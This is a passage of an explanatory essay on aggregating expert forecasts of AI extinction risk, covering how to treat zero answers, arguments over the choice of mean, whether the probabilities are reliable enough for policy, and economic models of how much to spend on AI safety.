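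| Delay the release of AGI | Only if AGI arrives | Risk given AGI |
| Make AGI developers buy insurance | Only if AGI arrives | Risk given AGI |
| Set up an inspectorate now for later use | Partly now, partly if AGI arrives | Both |

Even when *w* cancels out, it affects priorities. At a *w* of 90%, the delay rule has an expected net benefit of only 0.2. If parliament has time for only one bill, a different bill with an expected net benefit of 0.5 should take priority.

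### Expected value and the choice of average

The philosopher Toby Ord used a decision problem to object to Sevilla's recommendation of the geometric mean of odds. One option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is worth 500 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. One expert puts *p* at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of 25.25, so one should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1% and an expected value of about 5, so one should take the certain 10.

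If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the gamble is still worth 25 under the arithmetic mean, but only about 0.005 under the geometric mean of odds. Even a prize of 500,000 would not beat the guaranteed 10. Ord thought this was crazy when one of the two experts sees a 10% chance of winning. If the second expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so no prize is large enough.

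Ord treats each expert as equally likely to be right, which is the assumption behind the arithmetic mean. Averaging the probabilities before valuing the gamble works here because the gamble's value is proportional to *p*.

This shortcut fails when value isn't proportional to the probability, as Ord showed with another example. Two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, which implies expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Averaging the yearly probabilities first would give about 20 years. The analyst should therefore work out the consequences of each forecast and then average those. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 0%, which implies that the institution will last forever, the average lifespan is infinite whatever the other expert thinks. Counting only the years up to a fixed date,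 such as 2100, keeps the average finite.

Sevilla replied that the best estimate of a probability doesn't depend on how it will be used. If the geometric mean of odds is more accurate, as it slightly was in tests on ordinary questions, the gamble is worth about 5, and anyone who finds that too low should raise the estimate for every purpose. He is right that nobody should believe 1% when forecasting and 5% when betting, but this leaves open which figure is more accurate when experts are so far apart. Ord's answer is correct if events with such forecasts happen 5% of the time, and Sevilla's is correct if they happen 1% of the time. Nobody has the data to determine which rate applies to extinction.

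The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness to the veto, because one high forecast can dominate it. Ord imagined two surveyors who put the chance that a rented house collapses tonight at 50% and at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, but Ord still wouldn't stay there. A critic answered that 50% is hardly believable for a house on the rental market, so the arithmetic mean of 25% mostly reflects one implausible forecast. If 99 forecasters say one in 100,000 and one says 10%, the 10% forecast accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean. Still, one high forecast among 100 can raise the mean by at most one percentage point, whereas a veto can lower the combined estimate by any amount.

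The two sides disagree less about impossibility theories than they seem to. Sevilla accepted that the arithmetic mean is correct for estimates that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, and "AGI is impossible" and "AGI is possible" are mutually exclusive. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, he kept the geometric mean of odds as his default but allowed for exceptions. An analyst can follow both sides by giving the impossibility theory a weight and using the geometric mean of odds only for forecasters who think AGI is possible.

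### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't use any of these figures. It gives three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past events, calculating from a trusted model, or relying on the forecaster's judgement. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events or model, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

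A good track record can't justify trusting such numbers, they argue. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the quadratic score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster who inflates every tiny risk to 1% could therefore go undetected for a whole career.

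The logarithmic score rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they add that the infinite penalty for a wrong zero encourages these forecasters to report the high end. They concede in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. Calculations of expected loss still need the mean.

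Their argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject. An expected-value calculation doesn't provide one, however carefully the analyst has handled the zeros.

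The usual reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on the size of its benefits and harms. She thinks that without a good model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She also says that her survey's results are rough, and that urgent further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

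Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The safety programme could become such a policy if it also improved ordinary cybersecurity. If that side benefit were worth 1, the programme would be worth its cost until *w* reached 60%, and if it were worth 3, the programme would cover its cost even at 100%. Nobody would then need to argue about Ben's zero. But a government that adopts only such policies treats every other policy as though *w* were 100%. It would reject the original programme even if everyone agreed that the risk was 10%.

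A reader commenting on the essay asked how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is reasonable. A government could meet that demand by requiring a restriction's expected benefits to exceed its costs by a wide margin, without having to set the risk at zero.

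Another commenter pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of its effects, which a forecast of doom doesn't provide. If astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably divert it, so the chance of extinction might be low, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the diversion. Similarly, if Ben says 0% because he expects governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, his answer is not an argument against the programme that would prevent it. The analyst has to estimate the risk without the programme.

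### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some people consider extinction so bad, because it would prevent all future lives, that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The safety programme shows how quickly a larger loss overwhelms an impossibility theory:

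| Loss from a catastrophe | The programme pays until *w* reaches |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 1 million | 99.94% |
| 1 billion | 99.99994% |
| Infinite | 100% |

If the loss is infinite, only a probability of exactly zero can stop the programme, so someone who distrusts this reasoning may be tempted to answer 0% to block it. The distrust is reasonable, but unless the person is certain, that answer misreports their belief. It would also count against cheap precautions that they might support.

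Disputing the size of the loss or the decision rule is more honest. A government could cap the value it places on any outcome, or announce that it will ignore risks below one in a million. The cutoff should apply to the total risk. Otherwise, officials could split a 0.1% risk into 10,000 scenarios of one in ten million each and dismiss them all.

Most forecasts of AI risk are far too high for this problem to arise. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no infinite losses, even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this conclusion, but anyone who rejects it has to dispute the 1%, the value of the lives or the effectiveness of the policies.

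### How much risk an economist's planner would accept

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases his calculation on the lives of people already alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction that materialises once, after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure drops to 8.3%.

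An impossibility theory with a weight of 50% would have the same effect, since it halves the risk. Jones's formula also gives the best spending for other weights, provided that his 1% is the risk if the theory is false:

| Weight on the theory (*w*) | Overall risk | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
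| 80% | 0.2% | 0% |

The best level of spending falls to zero when *w* is about 76%, although the risk is still about 0.24%, because even the first dollar would remove too little risk to be worth spending. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview that action makes sense because the risk is "there and not zero" and life is so valuable. But in his own model, a nonzero risk isn't enough to justify spending. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of them.

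The table also shows why a government should average the risks and then choose a budget, rather than average the budgets that believers and sceptics want. At a *w* of 80%, the weighted average of the believers' 15.8% and the sceptics' 0% is 3.2% of GDP, but the best budget for the combined risk is zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cares only about human welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task may take over the world's main decisions. Growth then rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, but humanity dies out at once if it doesn't. With a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.)

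This limit doesn't depend on *w*. Let *W*₀ be welfare with slow growth, *W*₁ welfare with fast growth, and *p* the risk of extinction after a takeover. If extinction is valued at zero, a takeover is worth the risk when (1 − *p*)*W*₁ exceeds *W*₀. If such AI is impossible, welfare is *W*₀ whatever the planner decides, so the impossibility theory adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

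A planner who compared the 0.28% limit with an unconditional forecast could make a disastrous mistake. Suppose the risk after a takeover is 10%, and the planner is 98% sure that a takeover is impossible. The unconditional risk is then 0.2%, which is below the limit, so the planner would approve a technology that has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it works at all.

Growiec and Prettner come close to mixing the two figures when they discuss Yann LeCun. They describe his estimate as a confident 0% in the text and as below 0.01% in a table. To illustrate the table's figure, they assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it takes over if it does. After a takeover, they assume a 1% chance that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they aren't, a 1% chance that they go wrong later and can't be corrected. They stress that these numbers are theirs, not LeCun's.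 The overall risk is then about 0.01%, but the risk after a takeover is about 2%, and the 1% chance of wrong goals from the start already exceeds the planner's 0.28% limit.

They also calculate that, from the moment of a takeover, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove those two 1% risks. They contrast this with the tiny sums the world now spends on AI safety, but a takeover has only a 0.5% chance in this illustration, so a person with these beliefs would pay much less today.

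The planner's attitude to risk matters far more than any of this. Lowering the risk-aversion parameter from the baseline of 1.5 to 1, which means that each increase in wealth adds somewhat more to welfare, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%. With a parameter of 2, the acceptable risk drops to about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals support them, but they admit that nobody knows how well such studies describe humanity's attitude to its own extinction.

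### Recomputing the decision

Before publishing a recommendation, the analyst should repeat the calculation for each reasonable treatment of the zeros. It helps to start with the break-even risk, which for the original safety programme is 6%, since 1,000 × 6%/20 = 3. The earlier panel of ten forecasters, two of whom answered zero, gives these results:

| Treatment of the two zeros | Estimated risk | Benefit | Worth a cost of 3? |
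|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, zeros included | 10.3% | 5.15 | Yes |
| Median, zeros included | 5% | 2.50 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros included | 0% | 0 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros set to one in a million | 0.8% | 0.42 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros set to 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.62 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros dropped | 7.4% | 3.72 | Yes |
| The same, with a weight of 5% on an impossibility theory | 7.1% | 3.54 | Yes |
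| The same, with a weight of 20% on an impossibility theory | 6.0% | 2.98 | No |

The recommendation changes with the treatment, and the analyst should report this instead of presenting only one row. The last two rows also show that the decision depends on whether *w* is above or below about 19.5%, which is more useful to argue about than the choice of formula. If the programme cost 0.3, the break-even risk would be 0.6%, and the government should approve it under every treatment except the literal zero. If it cost 7, the break-even risk would be 14%, and the government should reject it under every treatment. In those two cases, the government could decide without settling what the zeros mean.

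When the answer does change, the easiest next step is to ask the two forecasters what they meant. If they were protesting against the question, the analyst can drop their answers, and the programme passes. If they had rounded down from 0.1%, the programme passes with the arithmetic mean but fails with the geometric mean of odds, so the analyst still has to justify the choice of formula. If they believe a theory that implies zero probability, the government needs to decide whether that theory deserves a weight of more than 19.5%.
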